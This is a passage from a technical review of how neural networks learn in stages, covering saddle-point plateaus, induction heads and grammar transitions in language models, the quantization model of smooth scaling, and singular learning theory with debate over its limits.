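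They tested the formula on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. In one test, they fixed the unknown constant from a single MNIST condition and then predicted the escape times for other starting scales, other targets and CIFAR-10. The predictions were close, and also held for gradient descent with finite steps and for SGD. This is much stronger evidence than a fit to curves already seen, though "escape" here means that the signal passes a small threshold, which can happen before the loss visibly drops.

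In their analysis, when the target combines several nonlinear features of the input and the network has a single output, the network starts learning all the features together as it leaves the saddle. It first learns one linear direction, whose overlap with each feature grows in a fixed proportion set by the data. A sharp first drop in the loss therefore does not imply that the network has learned just one feature. Features with opposing contributions to Γ partly cancel, which delays the escape from the saddle even if each feature is strong on its own.

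The formula requires Γ to be greater than zero. If a target depends only on a combination of inputs, such as whether two random signs agree, no single input correlates with it, so Γ is zero. For such targets, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) link training time to "leap complexity", roughly the largest number of new input variables that a network must combine at once to make progress.

### What remains unproved

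No theorem covers what a deep nonlinear network does after its first escape, except where it behaves like a linear one. Rawal and DeWeese leave open when the network learns the nonlinear part of the target, which a linear network could not learn. Zhang and colleagues base their argument about later saddles in two-layer networks on the similarity between the equations near each saddle and those near the origin. This similarity makes a repeated pattern plausible, but it does not show that training reaches the next saddle from a direction that allows the pattern to continue. Their simulations of networks with more layers, including a linear transformer, do show saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

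When a deep network moves to a more complex solution, it could add an effective unit in one layer, several layers or all of them, and no theory predicts which. A transformer might even add whole layers, because its skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, so a layer can contribute almost nothing at first and become useful later. Zhang and colleagues see a hint of this in a finding that large transformers keep their performance after researchers remove up to half of the deeper layers and retrain briefly. That finding concerns trained networks and does not establish the order in which the layers became useful.

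This gap matters for mechanisms that depend on units in different layers working together. The two-layer theory explains how a single head grows ahead of the others when it lowers the loss by itself, but not how a group of heads develops when they are of little use until all of them are in place.

Researchers also don't know whether the embedded critical points are the only ones. If they were the only ones under reasonable conditions, then at every plateau the network would be computing something a narrower network could compute, and researchers could look for that narrower network. Particular datasets may create other critical points unrelated to narrower networks, and a plateau near one of those would need a different explanation.

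## Sudden changes and smooth loss curves in language models, 2022 to 2026

The networks theorists can analyse are much simpler than language models, which combine many layers with softmax attention. So evidence about language models comes mostly from observing them during training. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Its loss on a token is low if it gave that token a high probability, and the loss curve shows the average over many tokens. Researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

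From 2022 onwards, researchers using such comparisons found abilities and internal mechanisms that appear within a small part of training. The total loss of a large model, however, falls along a smooth, predictable curve. These observations are compatible because a sum of many sudden changes can be smooth.

### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and reported the best-known jump (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model reads "Mrs" again, the head makes "Dursley" more likely. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so the head applies a simple general rule and does not need a stored fact.

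The rule requires two attention heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came before. The induction head attends to a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token there. Induction heads are therefore an example of the kind of mechanism that the two-layer theory does not explain.

Olsson and her co-authors measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. In models with more than one layer, this difference started below 0.15 nats (a nat is the unit of loss based on natural logarithms) and rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. The difference hardly changed afterwards, and it was about the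 same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters (weights). The larger model still predicts better, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens of a passage.

Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump where the loss briefly fell faster. Elsewhere, the loss fell more and more slowly. Single-layer models, which cannot normally form induction heads, had no bump and little in-context learning.

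Some predictions got worse after the transition. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". The models now predicted "Dursley" a third time, and their loss on "Potter" went up. Linear networks make false predictions in a similar way, when they learn a useful general pattern before its exceptions.

The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is stronger for small models than for large ones. In small models with only attention layers, the researchers removed individual heads and found that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models that also have fully connected layers, removing these heads again reduced in-context learning, but interactions between layers make it hard to say how much of it the heads account for. The researchers did not remove heads from the full-scale models, which have 13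 million to 13 billion parameters, so the main evidence there is that the changes coincided. These models also had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, nearly all at twice the step count of the previous one. About one checkpoint falls inside the window, which is too few to show how sudden the change was.

Olsson and colleagues found further causal evidence by changing the architecture. They let each head compare the current token with a mixture of an earlier token and its predecessor, so that one layer was enough for induction. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it sooner than before. The training schedule cannot explain this difference, because the modified and ordinary models were trained on the same schedule. In large models, however, the window may mark the point where the model learns to combine layers in general. That would enable other mechanisms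 too, so induction heads might be only one of several causes.

The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is only perhaps 1 to 2 per cent of the whole of training for a large model. But someone watching the run at 5 billion tokens would have seen the ability develop over half of the training so far.

### Grammar in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found two jumps, the second of which depends on the first. They trained BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in randomly hidden words. In three runs with different random starts, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. As the fall began, some attention heads started to link words that belong together grammatically, such as a verb and its object. These links stopped improving while the loss continued to fall. The model then began to do well on BLiMP, which tests whether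 a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

The researchers dated each jump by the point where the curve bends most sharply upwards. Even a smooth curve has such a point, so the method cannot prove that a jump occurred. The evidence for the jumps is the shape of the curves, which was similar in all three runs.

To test whether the grammatical links caused the later ability, the researchers penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words during training. The table gives results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score 0.50 on BLiMP.

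| Grammatical attention | Loss | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppression removed both jumps and lowered the grammar score, so the model needs this kind of attention to reach its usual level. It still scored well above chance, so some grammatical knowledge can develop without it. Rewarding this attention throughout training led to the highest loss. Suppressing it briefly at the start helped slightly, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

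The model with suppressed attention had an earlier drop in loss, at about 6,000 steps, when it learned some alternative strategy. If the researchers lifted the penalty well before this drop, the grammatical links formed as usual. If they waited until after it, the usual jump in these links never occurred. Lifting the penalty during the drop produced the worst models. In the diagonal networks, a shortcut only delayed the better solution, but in BERT the alternative strategy apparently blocked the suppressed one for the rest of the run, so the mechanism a network acquires can depend on what it learned first.

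### Public checkpoints, 2025 and 2026

Several organisations have since published checkpoints of larger models, such as the Pythia and OLMo families. Studies of these checkpoints suggest that the earliest transitions recur in models of different sizes. Later changes vary more between models.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with many combinations of batch size *B* (the number of passages per training step) and context size *C* (the number of tokens in each passage). They also used public Pythia models. The number of training tokens at which induction heads start to form was close to

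N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

Varying model size from 50 million to 7 billion parameters made no significant difference. With 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or 0.02 per cent of a 4-trillion-token training run. Doubling the batch size delays the transition by 55 per cent in tokens but brings it forward by 23 per cent in steps. How often pairs of tokens repeat affects how steeply the heads strengthen afterwards. The heads did not form when the context had 16 tokens or fewer.

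Aoyama and colleagues left out OLMo because they expected its first checkpoint, at about 4 billion tokens, to come after the transition. However, Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, dates the formation of induction heads in OLMo 1B to 23 billion tokens. The discrepancy may arise because Aoyama and colleagues tracked the strongest head, while Xu looked for the point when most of the final set of induction heads had passed a threshold. On Xu's criterion, two-thirds of the final set were in place within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training in each of three models. The ability lasted, although many other heads that qualified at that stage dropped out later, so the early and final sets shared only about a third of their combined members.

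Xu also tracked attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token whatever the text contains. Their share grew gradually in Pythia 1B and in OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. In OLMo 1B, it rose from 7 to 70 per cent between two neighbouring checkpoints, but these were at 117 and 264 billion tokens, so the rise could have been gradual there too.

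Grammar again develops early. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) treats grammatical attention and induction heads as two signs of a single early transition. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that Pythia-1B's accuracy on BLiMP rose from about 50 per cent to above 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. OLMo-1B improved in stages, with changes in accuracy and internal activity at about 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens. The grammar transition therefore still occurs in models with a billion parameters, but it is more spread out in OLMo-1B.

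Language models tend to learn in a similar order. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All the models' predictions first matched the frequencies of single words, then those of longer and longer word sequences. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) likewise reports that skills emerge in a stable order across model families. The order can be stable whether models learn each skill suddenly or gradually.

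Some changes come much later in training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) examines 45 checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model. The number of retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in a text, stayed near 100 for the first 2 trillion training tokens, then rose about 3.5-fold. The paper calls the rise abrupt but does not claim a formal phase transition, because the rise was observed in a single run and might depend on the data or the learning-rate schedule.

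Some of the later changes depend on model size. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tests OLMo-2 models on prompts that attach labels to items. Both the 1-billion-parameter and the 7-billion-parameter model could copy a repeated label at their first checkpoints, after 21 and 42 billion tokens. In harder prompts, each label appeared only once, so the model had to match items by class. The larger model could do this with 67 per cent accuracy by 630 billion tokens, but the smaller model never learned to do it. The five checkpoints of the larger model are too few to show how quickly it learned.

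The largest model in these checkpoint studies has 12 billion parameters, and Olsson's largest has 13 billion. Any claim that the same transitions occur at the same points in much larger models is an extrapolation.

### How steps can add up to a smooth curve

A language model's reducible loss, the part that training can remove, approximately follows a power law, shrinking in proportion to a negative power of model size, data or training time. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that this smooth curve is a sum of many sudden improvements.

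They assume that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a given skill or not. It learns the skills in order of how often the text calls for them, and the *k*-th most useful skill comes up with a frequency proportional to

k^(−(a+1)),

where *a* is a positive constant. In the simplest version, every skill lowers the loss by the same amount whenever it is needed. Once a model has learned *n* skills, its reducible loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others. Adding up these frequencies for every *k* above *n* gives approximately n^(−a)/a, so the reducible loss falls as n^(−a).

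The contribution of a single skill follows directly. The *n*-th skill removes an amount proportional to n^(−(a+1)) from a loss proportional to n^(−a)/a, which is a share of

a/n.

For *a* = 0.5, the tenth skill removes about 5 per cent of the reducible loss and the thousandth about 0.05 per cent, which is too small to see in the total loss even if the model learns the skill instantly. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of only 0.083 as language models grow, which makes the thousandth skill's share about 0.008 per cent. A visible bump is therefore most likely early in training, when a model has learned few skills, and this fits the timing of the induction bump.

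The steps would also overlap. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the time to learn a skill may be inversely proportional to how often it comes up, much as the waiting time of a mode in a linear network is inversely proportional to its strength. If each skill rose like one of those modes, it would take about a third of its waiting time to go from 10 to 90 per cent. With *a* = 0.5, around 200 skills would then be partway through their rise when the thousandth was half learned, so a closer look at the total loss would not separate their steps.

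### Testing the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. The answer to each subtask is whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even, and a separate set of bits specifies which subtask to solve. The subtask frequencies follow a power law with *a* = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the total loss fell smoothly. This shows that the explanation can work in a trained network, but not that language has the same structure, because the researchers built both the separate steps and the power law into the task. No single bit predicts the answer to a subtask, and tasks with this property are known to produce plateaus.

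Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia language models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens fell sharply at one model size, but on most it fell gradually over several sizes. They interpret the gradual improvement as several skills contributing to the same prediction. That may be right, but it makes their theory hard to refute, because any gradual improvement can be described as a sum of smaller steps. They also had only one training run per model size, so some of the sharp changes could be noise.

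They then tried to count the skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, and grouped those that would change the model's weights in similar ways. Many groups made sense, including one of tokens where the model continues a numbered sequence. If the groups are skills, their sizes should follow the same power law as the skills' frequencies. The measured slope was −1.24, and the researchers put its uncertainty at 0.2 or more. This is consistent with the −1.08 expected from the loss curve, but a slope of −1.24 implies *a* = 0.24, about three times the exponent measured from the loss curve. The test can therefore rule out only large errors in the theory.

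Michaud and colleagues consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. They also treat the skills as independent, although some may depend on others. The two jumps in BERT are an example.

### Deriving the steps from training

The quantization model assumes that a network learns each skill suddenly. Later studies derived these sudden changes from the training process, in models simple enough to solve.

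*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) uses the artificial task with many subtasks and represents each skill by a separate function. The strength of a skill is a product of trainable numbers, so it rises like a mode in a deep linear network. Because the skills do not interact, one can calculate the total loss as a function of training time, data, model size and computation, including the constants in front of the power laws. The model's equations produce both the smooth loss curve and the jumps in individual skills.

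That calculation gives the network its skills as ready-made functions, but in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025), the network has to find them. A two-layer student learns from a two-layer teacher, as in Saad and Solla's work, but here the teacher has many hidden neurons, each with its own direction and output weight. The neurons' responses have no linear or quadratic part, so a random student gets almost no signal about their directions at first. Ren and colleagues derived a sharp transition time for each direction. When the output weights follow a power law, these transitions add up to a smooth power law in the number of training steps. They also obtained exponents for the amount of data and the size of the student.

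*Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026) extends the argument to networks that build up features over several layers. It shows that many sharp transitions can combine into a smooth curve as the number of training examples grows. The proof assumes random Gaussian inputs, a hierarchy fixed in advance, and training one layer at a time, whereas language models train all their layers together.

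These results show that, given a power law in the data, ordinary gradient-based learning can proceed in steps that add up to a smooth loss curve. But the teacher's neurons point in perpendicular directions, and a language model's skills may not be as separate.

### Looking for steps in individual tokens

If the total loss hides sudden changes, they should be easier to find in smaller parts of it. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the changes in loss by the directions in which the weights moved, then grouped examples whose loss changed together. In models trained on arithmetic and on English, they found groups with sudden improvements that the average hid. Many of these groups corresponded to a recognisable skill.

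*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at a much larger scale, with more than 110 training runs, models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens. The team, mostly at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, tracked the loss on individual tokens in fixed passages. They fitted each token's loss with an S-shaped curve like that of a single mode in a linear network. The fit gives the time, size and width of the token's main drop in loss.

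The drops had similar shapes whether they came early or late, but their timing varied far more. Many tokens became predictable early and progressively fewer did later, roughly following a power law. The researchers then replaced every token's drop with the same average drop, keeping only the timing of each original. This reconstruction closely matched the rate at which the total loss fell. The match also held when they varied the amount of data or the size of the model instead of the training time.

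The result is much more direct evidence than the Pythia experiments that a smooth loss curve can be the sum of many sudden drops, but the fitted curve can make each drop look more sudden than it is. An S-shaped curve can be narrow or wide, so it can also fit a gradual decline. Fitting only one curve to each token also leaves out smaller improvements before or after the main drop. Michaud and colleagues found that most tokens improved at several model sizes. Part of the difference may come from what each team measured.

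Wang and colleagues also used the timings to adjust the training data. They increased the share of texts with many tokens due to become predictable between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and the model's loss on held-out text fell about 11 per cent faster. The timings therefore carry over from one run to another well enough to be useful. The intervention would work equally well if the drops were gradual, as long as they came at predictable times.

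### All-or-nothing scores

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. According to Chen and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that many sudden jumps in ability result from how the tests are scored. A test that counts only completely correct answers can make steady progress look sudden.

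Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability. The score changes as follows.

| Each token correct | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |

Accuracy on single tokens can rise steadily while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. The balance-scale studies had the same problem.

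The objection concerns comparisons between models of different sizes, whereas these transitions occur during the training of one model. It applies to them only if the measure has a threshold, and the induction transition does not depend on one. The loss, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, and the average attention of a head are continuous measures, and all three changed in the same window. Aoyama and colleagues also measured the average rank the model gave the correct token. This rank improved abruptly at about the same time as the heads formed, slightly before accuracy did, because accuracy rises only once the correct token ranks first.

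The grammar transition in BERT also does not depend on a scoring threshold. The loss, which involves no scoring rule, falls steeply, and Chen and colleagues report that the jumps persisted on continuous measures. The jumps also persisted when the researchers measured progress by the size of the weights instead of the number of steps. The jumps on the artificial subtasks are drops in loss, so they do not depend on a threshold either.

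The case is weaker for some of the public checkpoints. Accuracy on BLiMP is an all-or-nothing score, though in Pythia-1B the model's internal activity also changed substantially over the same period. Attention sinks and retrieval heads are measured by counting the heads that meet a criterion, so the count would jump if many heads strengthened gradually and met the criterion at the same time. Measuring the average strength of these heads could settle whether the change was sudden or gradual.

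Differences between random starts also make model sizes harder to compare. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines models trained to add and then tested on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, some runs did well and others did badly, with few in between. A researcher who trained one model of each size could see a jump or a smooth rise, depending on which group each run fell into. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps, but that the split between runs remains. The share of runs with a capability can therefore rise steadily as models grow, even though each run either has it or lacks it.

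### A widely used skill that arrives late

A smooth total loss curve can be the sum of many abrupt drops at different times or of many gradual ones, so it neither shows nor rules out sudden drops in parts of the loss. Michaud and colleagues allow that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation for language models.

The total loss limits how large a sudden change in one part of it can be. The share *a*/*n* applies to skills that a model learns in order, from most to least used. A skill that many predictions need could still arrive late, perhaps because it depends on several others, and would then have a much larger effect on the loss. Suppose a model learns the tenth of the first 1,000 skills last. With *a* = 0.5, that skill removes a third of the remaining reducible loss. With the exponent of 0.083 measured for language, it removes about 1.2 per cent, which is still small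 but roughly 145 times the share of the thousandth skill.

This drop would be easier to notice if it happened quickly. Under the quantization model's assumptions, ordinary progress would reduce the loss by the same 1.2 per cent in about 17 per cent more training. A late skill that formed much faster than that would produce a visible step in the loss curve. If it took as long to form as induction heads did, relative to the training before it, it would make the curve only slightly steeper.

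## Singular learning theory applied to training, 2009 to 2023

In the saddle account, a plateau occurs because small weights grow slowly. Bayesian statistics offers another explanation for stages, in which a simple solution remains the most probable until there is enough data to justify a more complex one. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the underlying theory, called singular learning theory, and set it out in his 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. By 2023 other researchers were applying it to networks trained by gradient descent, which Watanabe's theorems do not cover.

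Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights instead of choosing a single best one. It starts with a prior distribution over the settings. After *n* samples, it multiplies each setting's prior probability by e^(−nL) and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior distribution. L is the average loss on the samples, where the loss on a sample is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave it. If one setting has a loss 0.01 higher than another, every 100 further samples divide its probability relative to the other by about 2.7.

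### Why counting weights misleads

Statisticians often measure a model's complexity by its number of adjustable weights, *d*. This works for regular models, where different weights always give different predictions and every small change in the weights has a measurable effect. Neural networks are singular, meaning that they don't meet these conditions. In the two-weight chain, every pair with *ab* = 1 computes the same function. In larger networks, the copied and idle units that Fukumizu and Amari studied also allow some weights to change without changing the function.

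Counting weights gives the same complexity for every solution a network can reach, whether half of its units are idle or all are active. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted a quantity of Watanabe's to measure the complexity of an individual solution.

Within a small ball centered on a local minimum, V(ε) is the volume of the region where the loss is within ε of its value at the minimum. For a single weight *w* with loss *w*², this region is the interval from −√ε to √ε, so V = 2ε^(1/2). For the loss *w*⁴, V = 2ε^(1/4).

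| Tolerance ε | V for loss w² | V for loss w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the first volume a hundredfold and the second only tenfold. Watanabe proved that for a broad class of smooth losses the volume always follows such a law as ε goes to zero:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, or the local learning coefficient (LLC) when the volume is taken around one solution. It is 1/2 for *w*² and 1/4 for *w*⁴. The whole number *m* is often 1, in which case the logarithm disappears. A low λ means that many nearby settings are almost as good, so the solution is highly degenerate. Lau and colleagues explain that halving an already small tolerance requires about λ more bits to specify the weights. The overall width of the valley affects only the constant *c*.

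With two weights and the loss *w*₁² + *w*₂², λ is 1, which is half the number of weights, as in every regular model. For the two-weight chain, λ is only 1/2, because the loss doesn't change along the curve of solutions. If the chain's target is 0 instead of 1, the solutions form two lines that cross at the origin, where λ is still 1/2 but *m* is 2, because the crossing adds a little extra volume.

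### The free energy formula

The posterior probability of a region of weights depends on both its lowest loss and its volume. After *n* samples, a setting contributes much only if its loss is within about 1/*n* of the lowest in the region. By the volume law, such settings fill a volume proportional to n^(−λ), ignoring logarithms. The total weight of the region is therefore about e^(−nL) n^(−λ), where L now stands for its lowest loss. The negative logarithm of this total is the free energy:

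F = nL + λ log n + lower-order terms.

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. For regular models, where λ = *d*/2, the leading terms of the free energy give the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between statistical models. The lower-order terms include a constant that depends on the prior and on the size of the region.

The cost of a poor fit grows in proportion to *n*, but the cost of complexity grows only with its logarithm. A simple region with a higher loss can therefore have most of the probability when there are few samples, and lose it to a complex, more accurate region when there are many. If the complex region has a loss lower by ΔL and a learning coefficient higher by Δλ, the odds in its favour are

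e^(nΔL) / n^Δλ,

ignoring the lower-order terms. They are even when n / log n = Δλ/ΔL.

If the complexity gap Δλ is 10 and the loss gap ΔL is 0.001 per sample, the odds are even when *n* / log *n* = 10,000, which gives *n* ≈ 117,000. Around that point, each further sample adds about 0.00091 to the logarithm of the odds. Moving from odds of 1:9 to 9:1 requires an increase of 4.39, which takes about 4,800 samples, or 4 per cent of 117,000.

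In general, this interval takes up a fraction of the wait equal to roughly

4.39 / (Δλ (log n − 1)).

A larger complexity gap therefore makes the switch relatively sharper. The table keeps the loss gap at 0.001 and varies the complexity gap.

| Complexity gap | Even odds at | From 1:9 to 9:1 | Share of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,100 samples | 4,900 samples | 54% |
| 10 | 117,000 samples | 4,800 samples | 4% |
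| 100 | 1,420,000 samples | 4,700 samples | 0.3% |

The switch takes nearly the same number of samples in each row, and only the wait before it changes. Smaller starting weights have a similar effect in the two-weight chain. But the chain passes through every intermediate value of *ab*, whereas a Bayesian switch moves probability directly from one region to the other. If the weights in between fit the data badly, they never have much probability, so the complex solution need not go through a half-finished version.

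### Six inputs in two dimensions

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the formula on a network small enough to analyse exactly. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The model, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, receives six numbers, compresses them into two hidden dimensions and has to reproduce them. Only one input is nonzero at a time, with a random value between 0 and 1. The network has 12 weights and six biases, and applies a ReLU to its outputs.

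Each input's two weights form an arrow in the plane. Chen and colleagues proved that the loss has critical points where the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. In a 5-gon, five arrows have equal length and the network ignores the sixth input. In a 6-gon, the network represents all six inputs. A variant of the 5-gon gives the ignored input a small positive bias, so the network outputs that input's average value.

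| Solution | Ways to move at no cost | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 4 | 7 | 0.0687 |
| 5-gon with positive bias | 1 | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| 6-gon | 1 | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

For these solutions, λ can be found by counting the independent ways to change the parameters without changing the loss. A regular model with 18 parameters would have λ = 9, and each such way subtracts 1/2. Rotating the whole figure is always one of them. In the plain 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary within limits, which adds three more.

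The formula predicts that the posterior switches from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at *n* = 601. Without its constant for the prior, the prediction would be about 445, so lower-order terms can matter at small *n*. Chen and colleagues checked the prediction by drawing random weight settings from the posterior for ten datasets of each size, and found that the switch came between 600 and 700 samples. The formula is exact only as *n* goes to infinity, so this agreement is good evidence that it can also be useful at a few hundred samples. Below 400 samples, the method for classifying the solutions became unreliable.

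The complexity gap is only 1.5, so the switch is gradual relative to the number of samples needed to reach it. The predicted odds between the 5-gon and the 6-gon alone go from 1:9 at 477 samples to 9:1 at 721.

Chen and colleagues then trained the same network with SGD on 1,000 samples. They started some runs close to a 4-gon, to make early plateaus more likely, and another 400 from weights drawn from the posterior at *n* = 100. The loss levelled off at the values of the known critical points, and the estimated LLC stepped up each time the loss dropped. One observed sequence went from a 4-gon to a 5-gon and then to the 5-gon with a positive bias.

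SGD and Bayesian learning therefore moved through the same family of solutions in the same general direction, from simple and inaccurate to complex and accurate. But the researchers never saw SGD go from a 5-gon to a 6-gon, the clearest switch in the posterior. They suggest that this step may be possible but very improbable, for example because the two regions are far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss.

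The timing also differs. The calculated switch from the 4-gon to the 5-gon comes at about 380 samples, and the switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at 601. The SGD runs had 1,000 samples from the first step, so the 6-gon should have been the most probable of these solutions before training began. A shortage of data therefore cannot explain why these runs stayed on their plateaus.

Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior also switches between the same two solutions at some sample size. A switch in the posterior need not have a matching transition in training. Their calculations support the hypothesis for most of the transitions they saw and are inconclusive for two. However, if one ignores the constants, almost any transition that lowers the loss and raises λ meets the condition, because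 there is then a sample size at which the posterior gives the two solutions equal weight. The hypothesis adds the claim that complexity rises as the loss falls, but it does not predict when, or whether, training makes the transition.

### Samples are not steps

The toy model illustrates the main objection to applying the theory to trained networks. In Bayesian inference, *n* is the number of samples, and the posterior covers all weight settings at once, so its probability can shift to a distant region as soon as the data favour it. Gradient descent updates a single setting of the weights step by step, and a saddle or barrier can delay it however much data there is. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), which argues for using the theory in AI safety, acknowledges that the weights SGD finds are not necessarily the most probable ones.

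*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) derives a Bayesian theory of when attention heads that copy tokens appear. The theory agrees with ordinary training only if runs that got stuck at poor solutions are excluded. A Bayesian posterior with any randomness in it cannot get stuck in this way.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, tried to connect SGD to Bayesian learning. They modelled the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which some places are hard to reach. In their model, the weights eventually settle into a distribution that resembles the posterior within a region, adjusted for how accessible different parts of the region are. The derivation assumes that the learning coefficient is roughly constant in that region, which they say tends to hold away from phase transitions. The result therefore gives some support for treating a network between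 two transitions as Bayesian, but little for using the free energy formula to determine when the transitions happen.

A more modest approach treats Bayesian learning as an idealisation and tests its predictions on real networks. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used this idealisation to predict that a training example can help a network with another example at one stage and hurt at the next. The prediction held in a two-matrix linear network trained on a hierarchical task from Saxe's group. The example "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, then hurt while it was learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern. However, the same changes also follow from the growth of modes in the exact solutions for linear networks, so the test does not distinguish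 the Bayesian explanation from the saddle one.

### Skalse's criticism and the replies

The best-known published criticism concerns a different question. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise from limited data. A low learning coefficient means that many nearby weight settings give almost the same loss. It need not mean that the function is simple in the ordinary sense. His example is a model with 15 weights that computes

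θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

He claimed that this model would favour a complicated polynomial over a simple one, because more weight settings produce it.

The example is wrong in its details. With enough data to determine all five coefficients, each one contributes 1/2 to λ whether or not its true value is zero, for the same reason that λ was 1/2 for both targets of the two-weight chain. Every polynomial therefore has λ = 5/2, and only the logarithmic term differs. The general point is still correct, however. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the toy-model study and *The Local Learning Coefficient*, agreed in the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that one could construct a model in which λ does not match ordinary simplicity.

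Murfet thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more weights than it seems to need can generalise at all, but he agreed that it did not explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. In another comment, Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam pointed out that the theory does provide a precise result about generalisation: with *n* samples, the expected excess error of Bayesian predictions is about λ/*n*. That result does not explain why λ should be low for the networks and data that people use.

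Skalse also objected that the theorems assume unlimited data, a case that classical theory already handles. Murfet replied that whether the formulas work for realistic amounts of data is an empirical question, and cited the toy model as an encouraging case. Skalse dismissed the objection that Bayesian learning differs from gradient descent, because he considered the two similar in practice, and his own explanation of generalisation relies on that similarity. Murfet, though defending the theory, thought the difference was probably larger than Skalse did. Both expected the theory to be more useful for understanding phase transitions than for explaining generalisation, so the criticism only slightly weakens the case for using it to study stagewise learning.

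A later post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, notes that the free energy formula assumes a network's degeneracy is exact, for instance that unneeded modes in a linear network have a strength of exactly zero. In real weight matrices, the strengths often fall off as a power law, with many small values and no clear gap between the needed modes and the rest. The post argues that the formula then fails even as a rough approximation at realistic sample sizes, although the true free energy remains meaningful. Gaps in strength also determine whether a linear network learns in separate steps, so both SLT and the theory of linear networks predict the clearest stages for data with well-separated patterns.

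### Two reasons to wait

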